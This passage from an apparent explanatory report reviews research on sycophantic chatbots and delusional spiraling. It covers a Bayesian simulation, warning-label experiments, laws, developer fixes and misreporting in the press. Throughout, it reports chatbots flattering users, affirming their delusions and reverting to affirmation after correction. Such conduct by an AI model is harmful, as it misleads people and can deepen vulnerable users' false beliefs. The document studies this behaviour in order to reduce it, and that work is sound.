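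Some of that change was probably not persuasion. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, and the study counted a milder answer as movement in the chatbot's direction. A warning wouldn't prevent this shift, so the warnings may have blocked a larger share of the real persuasion than the percentages indicate. The shift doesn't affect the comparison between warned and unwarned people, because the researchers assigned the warnings at random.

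### Are the two results in conflict?

The studies' results conflict less than their headlines suggest. If political attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, a reduction of 2.1 points is about 0.08 standard deviations. The two sycophancy warnings reduced people's feeling of being in the right by 0.08 and 0.09.

Orchinik and Rand could detect such a small effect because they measured opinions before and after the conversation. On the same assumption, the margin of error in their first experiment was about 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.11 in the label experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of the size Orchinik and Rand found.

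Sycophancy is probably still harder to resist than open persuasion. A person warned about a chatbot that argues against her can protect herself by keeping her existing opinion. If the chatbot agrees with her, the warning helps only if it makes her less sure of that opinion. Telling her that the chatbot will agree "even when you are wrong" may do little if she is confident that she is right.

The topic may also matter. Participants in the label experiment were judging their own conduct, and admitting fault is usually more unpleasant than changing one's mind about zoning.

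Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating Citizens Against Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) helps to separate these two explanations because it concerns a chatbot that agrees with users about politics rather than personal matters. Inoculation means preparing people for a form of manipulation before they meet it. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes in political discussions. This suggests that warnings fail mainly because the chatbot agrees with users, not because the subject is personal. However, Ibrahim and colleagues don't give the size of the effect or its margin of error, so the same problem of small effects could apply.

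Wording is another possible explanation. The persuasion warning was longer than the banners, came before the conversation, and described a motive as well as a behavior. People tend to resist when they recognize that someone is trying to persuade them, and saying that a chatbot "may agree" with them doesn't suggest that it is trying to. More detail alone may not help, since telling people which side the chatbot would take added little to the general warning.

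None of these experiments gave people the same warning about the same subject while varying only whether the chatbot agreed or disagreed with them, so they don't show how much that difference matters. Orchinik and Rand caution that their result may not apply to factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories, which are closer to the beliefs in a delusional spiral.

### How the model's user would have responded

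In the simulations, a warning removes most of the risk because the informed user knows how much to discount the chatbot's replies. The warning would make a large difference even in a chat as short as those in the label experiment. The table, calculated from the paper's settings, shows the confidence of three simulated users who start at 50% and hear only agreement with the same view. The second user thinks there is a 90% chance that the bot is impartial and a 10% chance that it is sycophantic in every reply.

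| Agreements in a row | Naive user | User with a one-in-ten suspicion | Informed user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 58% | 53% |
| 3 | 77% | 65% | 57% |
| 5 | 88% | 61% | 59% |
| 8 | 96% | 53% | 60% |

The slightly suspicious user at first becomes more confident. But after the bot agrees with her eight times in a row, which an impartial bot would rarely do, she concludes that it is flattering her and disregards nearly everything it has told her.

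The chatbot in the label experiment was instructed to take the participant's side throughout, so its sycophancy rate was close to π = 1. Participants who saw a sycophancy banner had both the warning and a conversation that confirmed it. They trusted the chatbot a little less, but showed no difference close to the one between the first column and the other two. They may have doubted the chatbot in general without reconsidering how much evidence its agreement provided.

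The comparison is limited because the participants knew far more about their own disputes than the chatbot did, which gave them evidence that the simulated user lacks. Their rating of how right they were also isn't a probability. But if people respond to warnings as weakly as these results suggest, the model overstates how much an awareness campaign would achieve.

A warning could still help in a way the simulations leave out. The simulated user always stays for 100 rounds, but people who saw a sycophancy banner in a study by Ibrahim and colleagues said they were less likely to use the chatbot again. If they did use it less, they would receive fewer flattering replies, which would lower their risk of a catastrophic spiral. The researchers measured this intention after a single conversation, so it is uncertain whether it would last through weeks of heavy use. The participants were also ordinary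 volunteers, not people who were already spiraling.

### What the law requires

Most disclosure rules require companies to tell people that a chatbot is AI, but none of the four main rules compared here requires a warning about sycophancy.

| Rule | Notice that the user is talking to AI | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Yes, if a reasonable person could think the chatbot was human, with extra reminders for minors | No warning required |
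| New York's 2025 budget provision | Yes, at least daily and in chats lasting more than three hours | No warning required |
| New York S9051B | None required | Banned in chats with minors |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | Yes, unless it is obvious | No warning required |

*California SB 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which simulate an ongoing social relationship. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, and remind the user of this and suggest a break at least every three hours, according to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* adds that companies must state that companion chatbots may not be suitable for minors. This general warning about the product doesn't mention a tendency to agree with users.

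New York's budget provision applies to users of all ages and requires a notice, which the State Senate describes as a reminder that the user is not communicating with a human. A separate Senate bill would require a warning that companion chatbots can foster dependency and carry a psychological risk. That warning is closer to the impact banner, but it doesn't mention sycophancy either.

The notices that these laws require resemble the basic banner, which had no detectable effect in the label experiment. They may still be useful for their intended purpose, which is to stop people from mistaking a chatbot for a person. But there is no reason to expect them to protect people from sycophancy, and Torres and Brooks spiraled even though they knew they were using ChatGPT.

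New York's newer law regulates how chatbots behave. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, as Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits 12 features for minors, including outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user." Ibrahim and colleagues cite this bill as an example of lawmakers considering warning labels, but it does not require them.

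The law covers companion apps and any other generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in ordinary language, with exceptions for tools limited to purposes such as customer service. A company must keep the banned features away from every user in New York unless it has checked that the user is an adult, so the law should also cover adults who haven't verified their age. It doesn't protect verified adults from sycophancy.

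Violations can cost a company up to $25,000 each. The law doesn't define flattery or sycophancy, so it is unclear whether a chatbot breaks it by praising a child's good essay or by choosing true facts that support a child's false belief. The state attorney general can issue more detailed rules.

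## What has been done about sycophancy itself?

Neither truthfulness nor warnings removed the risk in the simulations, so Chandra and colleagues advise developers to reduce sycophancy directly. Developers have made progress on the behavior closest to delusional spiraling. In an independent test published in August 2026, the newest models reinforced simulated users' delusions or mania far less often than GPT-4o and other older models did. The remaining sycophancy may be harder to remove, partly because the tendency behind it also lets a chatbot accept a valid correction.

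### What a lower sycophancy rate would achieve

In the model, lowering π always helps a naive user. If she talks to a hallucinating sycophant with no time limit, halving π from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers her calculated risk of a catastrophic spiral from 44% to 25%. Halving it again to 0.2 lowers the risk to 9%, a larger proportional reduction.

For a warned user, however, the risk from the hallucinating sycophant is highest at moderate values of π, so a developer who cut π from 1 to 0.5 would increase that risk.

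This happens because moderate flattery is harder to notice. Suppose a user stays undecided and compares the bot's replies with her own remarks. An impartial bot would agree with her 50% of the time, and a hallucinating sycophant would agree 95% of the time at π = 0.9, 75% at π = 0.5 and 55% at π = 0.1. A standard statistical test would usually detect the bias within about ten replies at π = 0.9 and about 30 at π = 0.5. At π = 0.1 it would need nearly 800, but a simulated conversation has only 100 rounds.

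The result is a weak argument for leaving a chatbot very sycophantic. The warned user's risk stays around 1% or less on average, while cutting π from 1 to 0.5 lowers a naive user's risk from 50% to 31%. The cut also gives the warned user some honest replies to learn from. If the bot tells only the truth, her risk rises with π across the whole range, so every large cut helps her too. The experiments on warning labels suggest that most people respond more like the naive user.

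### OpenAI's changes since April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in late April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it flattered users heavily. The company later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Its pre-release checks did not include a specific test for sycophancy.

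On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and made responses that fell short of its standards 65% to 80% less frequent. It also changed its written principles to say that models should avoid affirming delusions, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports OpenAI's figure that the updated model met the company's standards in 92% of conversations involving psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms.

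These figures measure something narrower than sycophancy. One of the new tests presents conversations in which a user shows signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania, and another language model checks whether the reply breaks OpenAI's rules. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly, and cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. A test of this kind can also miss the early replies in a spiral, which matter most in the MIT and University of Washington model. Brooks started with a question about pi, and a chatbot could have encouraged his first ideas about number theory without replying to any obvious sign of illness.

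OpenAI broadened its testing in 2026. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open set of test conversations, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. OpenAI's October 7 safety assessment, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes this benchmark and tests in which simulated users try to provoke bad responses about mental health. Because these conversations adapt to the chatbot's replies, they are closer to a spiral than a fixed prompt is.

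A trend is difficult to establish from these publications. In its August 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI warned that readers should generally not compare scores from different system cards directly, because its policies, graders and test data change. Measuring progress since 2025 requires running the same test on old and new models.

### What independent tests have found

In August 2026, the research organization Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 model variants released from May 2024 to July 2026. Automated judges checked each conversation for 14 behaviors that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

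Even the worst of the newest models did this about half as often as the best of those three older ones. But Transluce designed many of the users as difficult cases, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. It also had to test the older models through the interface for software developers, because the companies no longer offer them in their consumer apps.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, and found large differences between the developer interface and the ordinary chat window. In the chat window, GPT-5 was less sycophantic and reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o. Behavior through the same developer interface also reversed within two months, so a published score may soon be out of date. Transluce found that the consumer apps were not generally safer than the developer versions, apart from displaying banners with sources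 of help. The two findings could both be true if the differences between the versions mostly cancel out across many models and behaviors.

Other tests measure agreement more directly. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a study in which users repeated a false statement, such as that a square has five sides, throughout a conversation. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* used multiple-choice exam questions and had the user suggest an answer that differed from the model's own. Results for current models depend heavily on what each test counts.

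| Test | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Conversations in which the chatbot reinforces delusions or mania | About 2% to 36% for the newest models |
| Study described by Hedrih | Replies that affirm a false statement the user keeps repeating | 0.08% to 12.3% across seven models |
| *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* | Questions on which the model switches to the user's answer | 21% for Claude Opus 5, 78% for Claude Sonnet 5 |

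None of these percentages can be used as the value of π. The first counts whole conversations, each of which contains many replies. The second comes closest because it counts individual replies, but chatbots are less likely to agree with obvious falsehoods. In the third, the user's suggestion was correct on half of the questions, so some of the switches were improvements. The tests show that sycophancy varies widely between models on sale at the same time, and that a low rate is possible.

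### Corrections that don't last

A chatbot's behavior can change during a conversation in ways that an average doesn't show. 404 Media reported on tests of five models with a simulated user who showed signs of delusion. The models that scored higher on safety became more cautious as the conversations went on. Slashdot lists the models as GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 and Claude were the safest, while Grok and Gemini performed worst.

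In the model of Chandra and colleagues, a chatbot that grows more cautious during a conversation leads users into false certainty much less often than one that starts out impartial and becomes sycophantic. If a hallucinating sycophant has a π of 0.8 for ten rounds and is impartial from then on, calculation suggests that about 5% of naive users would ever become 99% sure of the false claim. If the ten rounds were impartial and the sycophancy came afterwards, about 26% would.

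The caution has to last, however, and in some tests it didn't. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, tested Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model with simulated users who made delusional claims. When Luthra showed a chatbot the claims it had affirmed, this time outside the conversation, it criticized them correctly, so its agreement didn't come from a lack of knowledge.

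Luthra then intervened during the conversations by telling the chatbot to be honest, telling it that its replies had made the user more confident, or asking it to assess its own behavior. Each intervention led the chatbot to challenge the user openly, but it affirmed the claims again within a few turns of the user returning to the original subject.

Brief corrections like these would do little for the simulated user. In the table, she starts out 84% sure of the false claim, and the bot's π is 0.8. The table shows the calculated chance that she will go on to reach 99% confidence if the bot contradicts her a few times in a row and then returns to its earlier behavior.

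| Corrections in a row | Belief in the false claim afterwards | Chance of still reaching 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 98% |
| 1 | 77% | 94% |
| 2 | 69% | 84% |
| 3 | 60% | 66% |
| 4 | 50% | 44% |

Luthra's best explanation is that the chatbot uses its own earlier validating messages as a guide to what to say next, so a single instruction can't outweigh them. This fits Mehta and colleagues' finding, from chat logs, that chatbots' past statements strongly predicted their later ones. Luthra didn't test the explanation, and ran most of the interventions only on Haiku 5.5.

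A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations could cause a similar problem. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026) reports that context from long-term conversations can lead a model to mirror the user's views. A company might therefore reduce sycophancy in short tests without protecting heavy users from it.

### Do chatbots agree in order to please?

The model's sycophantic bot chooses its reply to validate the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026) questions whether language models work this way. The researchers tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude 5 models (Opus and Sonnet) on questions they could answer correctly. They added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer to each question and varied who made the claim.

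The models often adopted the wrong answer even when it didn't come from the user. They followed an expert or a reference work far more often than they followed the user, and they followed any source more often if the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a reliable source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. But an unsupported claim had more effect coming from the user than from a neutral third party.

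The researchers also told the models in some cases that the user would see the answer, and in others that only a private grader would. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount either way, so the models weren't simply telling the user one thing and the grader another.

The habit could still come from human approval, since training could reward agreement until a model gives the user's claims too much weight even when nobody is there to please. The test also used exam questions with definite answers, whereas people in a delusional spiral usually ask about matters that are harder to settle.

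The simulated user is misled because the chatbot's replies depend on her opinion, whether it is flattering her or mistaking her opinion for evidence. But the reason it agrees does matter for someone trying to leave a spiral. A chatbot that gives more weight to reliable sources than to its user might change its answer if she, or a worried relative, pasted in a good article that contradicts her.

A remedy that makes a chatbot ignore unsupported claims may also make it ignore good evidence. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did, but it also adopted a credible source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions against sycophancy had the same side effect. Across the four models, reductions in deference to the user were closely correlated with reductions in deference to credible sources (0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

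The researchers looked for a shared cause inside two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model has billions of weights, the numbers it learns in training. The researchers identified 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell and the models' general abilities hardly changed, but the models also became less willing to correct a wrong answer when a credible source pointed to the right one.

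When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same as in the original search. Repeating the original search with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviors only partly depend on the same weights. A more precise remedy might separate them.

The researchers found no consistent evidence that the mechanism behind factual deference also produces excessive praise or moral validation. Those behaviors are common in the chat logs of people who spiraled, so a developer could fix factual deference and still have a chatbot that calls a user's theory historic.

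### Remedies in training and in prompts

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) tried to train sycophancy out of a model without telling it which answers were correct. This could help with delusional claims, since developers can't prepare a correct answer to every theory a user might invent.

Their method borrows a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004 for surveys whose answers nobody can check. The model answers the same true-or-false question many times while the user presses one view. Each response also predicts how many of the others will say "true". An answer then earns a score for being more common than the responses predicted:

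information score = log (actual share giving the answer ÷ predicted share)

Suppose every response includes a prediction that 40% of responses will be "false", and 60% are. Each "false" earns log(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41, and each "true" loses the same amount. If the predictions already account for responses giving in to the user, agreement is no more common than predicted and earns nothing extra. A second score rewards accurate predictions, and the method stopped working when the researchers removed this second score.

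Mytsyk and colleagues prove that a sycophantic answer scores lower on average than an honest one when the group of responses is large enough. The proof assumes that each response behaves like a rational agent trying to maximize its own score. In their experiment, the share of answers the model changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

As a rough illustration, if those shares were values of π, the naive user's risk of a catastrophic spiral would fall from about 12% to under 2%. But the experiment used factual questions, and the method rewards a model for reporting its own belief, which may be wrong. The method performed about as well as two existing methods that need correct answers for training, and used considerably more computing power.

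Changing the prompt is much easier. Mytsyk and colleagues cite a finding by Dubois and colleagues that rewriting a user's assertion as a neutral question reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. In Chandra and colleagues' model, this would hide the user's opinion from the bot, so the bot couldn't tailor its reply to that opinion. A user can do the same by asking whether a theory has been tested without first saying that she believes it. This is harder in a long conversation, where her earlier messages have revealed her opinion.

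Prompts can also make matters worse. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) studied simulated users whose distress involved delusional beliefs. Asking a model to assess the user's distress backfired when the user described it in delusional terms. Only prompts that alerted the model to possible delusions and gave it explicit guidance fixed this problem. A chatbot focused on comforting someone may accept her account of what is wrong, so telling it to be more caring is a poor substitute for giving it instructions about false beliefs.

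### Pressure from officials and courts

Politicians have adopted much the same explanation as the paper. Chandra and colleagues quote Senator Amy Klobuchar, who told a Senate hearing that chatbots "are frequently designed to tell users what they want to hear." In December 2025, 42 US attorneys general wrote to AI companies demanding safeguards against sycophantic and delusional outputs. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026.

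In some private lawsuits, including Brooks's, plaintiffs claim that sycophancy is a defect in ChatGPT's design. Such claims often depend on whether the company could have chosen a safer design. Transluce's results suggest that by 2026 developers could build models that reinforced delusions much less often, but they don't establish what OpenAI could have done when it released GPT-4o in 2024. A plaintiff also has to connect the design to his or her own injury, and the paper's simulations can't establish that connection.

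## How was the paper reported, and how accurately?

Most press accounts correctly reported the central result, that a simulated user who reasons well can become sure of something false when her chatbot tends to agree with her. But many called the simulations a proof or made false certainty sound inevitable. Few gave the size of the risk to a warned user, which averages about 1% or less.

### From a viral thread to an incident database

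The authors submitted the paper on February 22, 2026, but much of the early coverage dates from the first week of April. Two events probably explain the delay. On March 26, Science published the experiments by Cheng and colleagues on personal quarrels, which gave writers a second study of sycophancy to discuss alongside this one. Then a thread about the paper spread on X.

According to Blockchain.News' *AI Chatbots and Delusional Spirals* (2026), a thread presented the paper as a mathematical proof that ChatGPT induces delusional spiraling. By April 1, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who studies AI, had posted about it. Critics objected that the paper offers a stylized model, that it proves nothing about what ChatGPT's designers intended, and that the argument conflates complex mental health problems with weak evidence. The Blockchain.News summary doesn't separate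 Mollick's words from other people's.

The first two objections are correct, but the third applies more to the thread than to the paper. The thread mentioned a user's 300-hour conversation and a San Francisco psychiatrist who had hospitalized 12 patients, neither of which came from the simulations. The paper also opens with real cases, but its conclusions are limited to how beliefs form.

Several more accounts appeared the next day. Dominguez (2026), in *MIT Proved ChatGPT Is Designed to Make You Delusional*, told newsletter readers that nothing companies were doing would work, then offered paying subscribers prompts to counter sycophancy. Inshorts' *MIT researchers prove AI chatbots like ChatGPT can send users in a 'delusional spiral'* summarized the story in a few lines. Shahid (2026), in *New MIT Study Warns AI Chatbots Can Make Users Delusional*, also used an alarming headline but told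 readers, "The study did not test real users."

Some accounts then treated the paper and the one in *Science* as a single study. Inshorts' *Study finds ChatGPT and AI chatbots are changing the way we think* (2026) attributed the findings to "a joint MIT and Stanford study", which doesn't exist. The two teams worked separately and used different methods.

The two studies also appear together in a database of AI harms run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots' Sycophancy Fuels Harmful Delusions and Mental Health Risks* (2026), classifies them as an "AI Incident", lists death among the harms, and describes the evidence as "empirical studies". One study is a simulation and the other measured how people felt about their quarrels, so neither observed a death. Chandra and colleagues mention deaths only when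 they introduce the problem, citing news reports. The entry labels its text as AI-generated and carries a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views, but someone counting incidents in the database could easily miss both.

Later articles usually covered the paper for local or commercial reasons. In August, PPC Land connected it to the advertisements that OpenAI had begun showing in ChatGPT 13 days before the paper was submitted. In October, OpenAI's claims of better mental health safeguards prompted an article on the Taiwanese site yam News, *2026迎合的算法AI如何將理性人推入妄想螺旋* (張, 2026). In November, the Brazilian newspaper Gazeta do Povo published a question-and-answer explainer, *MIT revela como chatbots levam usuários racionais ao delírio* (Mafra, 2026).

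### "Proof" and "guaranteed"

The Decoder used "formally prove" in its headline, but the article itself is fair. It describes a highly simplified probability model and leaves open how often spirals happen to real people.

United Nations University's essay *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* calls the paper "a formal mathematical proof" and claims that the spiral is "structurally guaranteed, regardless of the user's initial skepticism". Both parts of the second claim are wrong. Even when every reply is sycophantic, only half of the naive users become certain of the false claim. With an impartial bot, about 88% become certain of the truth within 100 rounds.

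Initial skepticism also matters, since a naive user who starts out 8% confident in the false claim almost never becomes certain of it.

The essay then describes the Science experiments as confirmation of the mechanism, but they support only one part of it, that endorsement makes people more convinced that they are in the right.

張 called the paper ironclad mathematical proof (數學鐵證) and described sycophancy as a mathematical necessity, not a bug that developers could fix. The simulations don't show that sycophancy is necessary. The researchers chose the sycophancy rate themselves, and spirals almost disappeared when they set it to zero. They advised developers to reduce sycophancy.

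Several writers also explained the spiral with a loop that differs from the one in the model. In the versions by United Nations University, Dominguez and 張, the user shares a hunch, the chatbot agrees, and she comes back with a bolder version. This describes what happened to Allan Brooks well. But the simulated user never makes her claim bolder, and she sometimes states the true view, which the chatbot also supports. These writers leave out that possibility, which may be why they thought the slide into delusion was certain.

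### Ninety-nine percent in ten rounds

The clearest numerical error is in the yam News article. 張 wrote that when the sycophancy rate reaches 0.8, a rational user is extremely likely to become 99% sure of something false within ten rounds. This is impossible under the paper's settings, because to reach 99% the user needs at least 12 more reports for the false claim than for the truth.

Ten unfavorable reports in a row would leave a naive user 98.3% sure. By calculation, about 3.5% of naive users would hear ten in a row from a hallucinating sycophant at that rate. Even over 100 rounds, a naive user's chance of a catastrophic spiral is about 44%.

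The mistake may come from the paper's plot of ten randomly chosen conversations at π = 0.8. Several lines fall steeply, and a hurried reader could confuse ten conversations with ten rounds.

PPC Land made a subtler error. It wrote that a bot that flatters one time in ten raises the odds that a user "ends" a long conversation 99% sure of something false, but the researchers counted users who reached 99% at any point. At that rate of flattery (π = 0.1), a naive user who has just reached 99% has a 54% chance of falling back below it after the next reply, so fewer users end the conversation at 99% or above than reach it at some point.

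### What happened to the two remedies

The results on truthful chatbots and warnings were harder to report because the effect of each remedy depends on the other. In the model, truthful sycophantic chatbots are the least harmful kind for users who haven't been warned about sycophancy and the most harmful kind for users who have, although warned users are much safer overall.

The Asia Business Daily's *AI Flattery Can Lead Even Rational Individuals Into Delusions* got the effect of knowing about AI's risks backwards. In the subheading, the newspaper told Korean readers that the more people know about these risks, the more vulnerable they become to flattery based on facts. The underlying finding compares the effects of two kinds of chatbot on warned users. It does not compare warned users with unwarned ones. Readers who believed the subheading might conclude that it is safer not to know about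 sycophancy.

The article also referred to "test subjects" and "participants", and described a catastrophic spiral as worsening paranoia that leads people to harm themselves and those around them. In the paper, a catastrophic spiral is defined only by a simulated user's level of confidence.

The Blaze Media opinion column *A new study reveals why chatbots can drive even smart, sane people crazy* (2026) interpreted the result on truthful chatbots to mean that too much truth sends users into conspiracy theories, but in the simulations, a bot that reported true facts at random did almost no harm. The column also blamed "recursion", which it defined as machine self-improvement, but the simulated bot follows the same rule in every round.

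An essay from United Nations University accurately explained the difficult point that a warned user can't simply ignore the chatbot, because its replies still carry real information. But the essay also recommended combining truthfulness with user education, without mentioning that the combination worked less well in the simulations than education alone.

Three shorter articles, from IBTimes UK (*Can AI Chatbots Make You Delusional?*), Blockchain.News (*MIT Study on Sycophantic Chatbots*) and the Indian non-profit CyberPeace, got the main finding broadly right but some details wrong. The table lists some of their errors, along with other brief ones from the coverage.

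| Statement | Where it appeared | What the paper supports |
|---|---|---|
| The rational user ended up delusional "Every time the model ran" | Dominguez | Half of naive users did at π = 1, and fewer at lower rates |
| The work came from "MIT and Berkeley" | Dominguez | MIT and the University of Washington |
| ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok can trigger spirals, according to the study | Inshorts | The researchers tested no commercial chatbot |
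| With either remedy, the problem "still happened a lot" | IBTimes UK | Both remedies lowered the rate, and warnings brought it to about 1% or less on average |
| A truthful flatterer is more dangerous than one that invents facts | Blockchain.News | True only for warned users |
| The conversation has four rounds | CyberPeace | Each of the 100 rounds has four steps |
| Leading models are sycophantic 50–70% of the time "in ambiguous situations" | CyberPeace | The estimate came from math and medical questions with known answers |

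### Words the authors didn't write

The longer accounts contain no interviews with the four authors, so readers learned the authors' views from the paper or from paraphrases of it. Some of the paraphrases went beyond the original.

The Asia Business Daily quoted the researchers as saying that fact-based flattery is better at "breaching the user's logical defenses and implanting delusions." That quote isn't in the paper. It may loosely paraphrase Chandra and colleagues' much drier observation that the factual bot is more effective than the hallucinating bots against an informed user.

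張 wrote that, according to the paper, sycophancy is hard to switch off because people enjoy affirmation. Chandra and colleagues do write that users reward agreeable answers, but they don't discuss how hard sycophancy would be to remove.

CyberPeace altered the meaning of a sentence from the paper with a small change. It quoted the researchers as stating that constant agreement might reinforce a user's beliefs and create a feedback loop. In the paper, the sentence begins with "Intuitively" and describes the popular theory they were about to test.

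PPC Land credited the model with the conclusion that the trait advertisers benefit from and the trait clinicians worry about are "not separable at the mechanism level," though it acknowledged that the model doesn't claim advertising causes sycophancy. It reasoned that validating conversations last longer and so leave room for more advertisements. The model can't show that flattery keeps people talking, because every simulated conversation lasts 100 rounds whatever the bot does. Companies may well have an incentive to keep users talking through flattery, but the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

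### A different MIT study

Headlines that credit "MIT" with a study of chatbot delusions don't always refer to this paper. MIT Media Lab's *The Chatbot Delusion Crisis* is about a different experiment. Pat Pataranutaporn and other MIT researchers had a large language model play users, including some with depression, to map how a mental health crisis might unfold during conversations with AI.

The two studies are easy to confuse because both teams simulated their users. Pataranutaporn's team generated conversations in ordinary language, while Chandra and colleagues modeled the user as an equation that receives ones and zeros. The role-playing study can therefore include symptoms and emotions that the Bayesian model leaves out, but it lacks an exact standard of rational belief to compare its users with. A report that mentions ideal Bayesians or the University of Washington is about Chandra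 and colleagues' paper.

### Why the paper was easy to overstate

The title states without qualification that sycophantic chatbots "cause" delusional spiraling. The abstract adds "in this model", but a headline writer who starts from the title won't see that. The researchers also call their work a "formal computational model". "Formal" here means that they stated their assumptions in precise mathematical terms, but several writers seem to have read it as "proved".

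The word "ideal" caused a different misunderstanding. A user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly can still be manipulated if she is wrong about her source. But United Nations University described the ideal Bayesian as someone who "by definition, should be immune to manipulation", and 張 wrote much the same.

Some coverage also applied the model to real people. Mafra wrote that it shows the human brain has difficulty neutralizing other people's agendas even when it knows about them. The model doesn't represent the brain, and its warned user neutralizes most of the bot's influence. The Decoder concluded that real people should fare worse than the simulated user, which goes slightly further than the authors' remark that human vulnerability shouldn't be a surprise.

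The choice of numbers in the paper probably shaped the coverage too. The only spiral rate that Chandra and colleagues state as a number in the text is 0.5, at π = 1. For warned users, they write that the rate is "significantly higher" than the baseline, meaning that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The size of that difference appears only in a chart, so someone working from the text alone would find one dramatic number and a warning that the remedies don't eliminate the problem.

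Reporters mostly reported the 50% figure correctly. The Decoder, PPC Land and Blockchain.News all said that it applies to a bot that flatters in every reply. The figure is still misleading on its own, because it also depends on the user starting undecided and trusting the bot completely.

PPC Land gave the fullest account of the study's limits. It called the work a simulation from the first sentence, listed the settings, and pointed out that the chart for warned users runs only to 0.015, compared with 0.6 for naive users. The Decoder reprinted the charts with a caption noting the much lower values for warned users. ThePrint was also careful to say, at the top of *Your AI chatbot keeps agreeing with you* (2026), that the researchers had used "mathematical modelling and computer simulations". But it gave no rates and left out the experiment on warnings, in which simulated users who knew about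 sycophancy were far safer than those who didn't.
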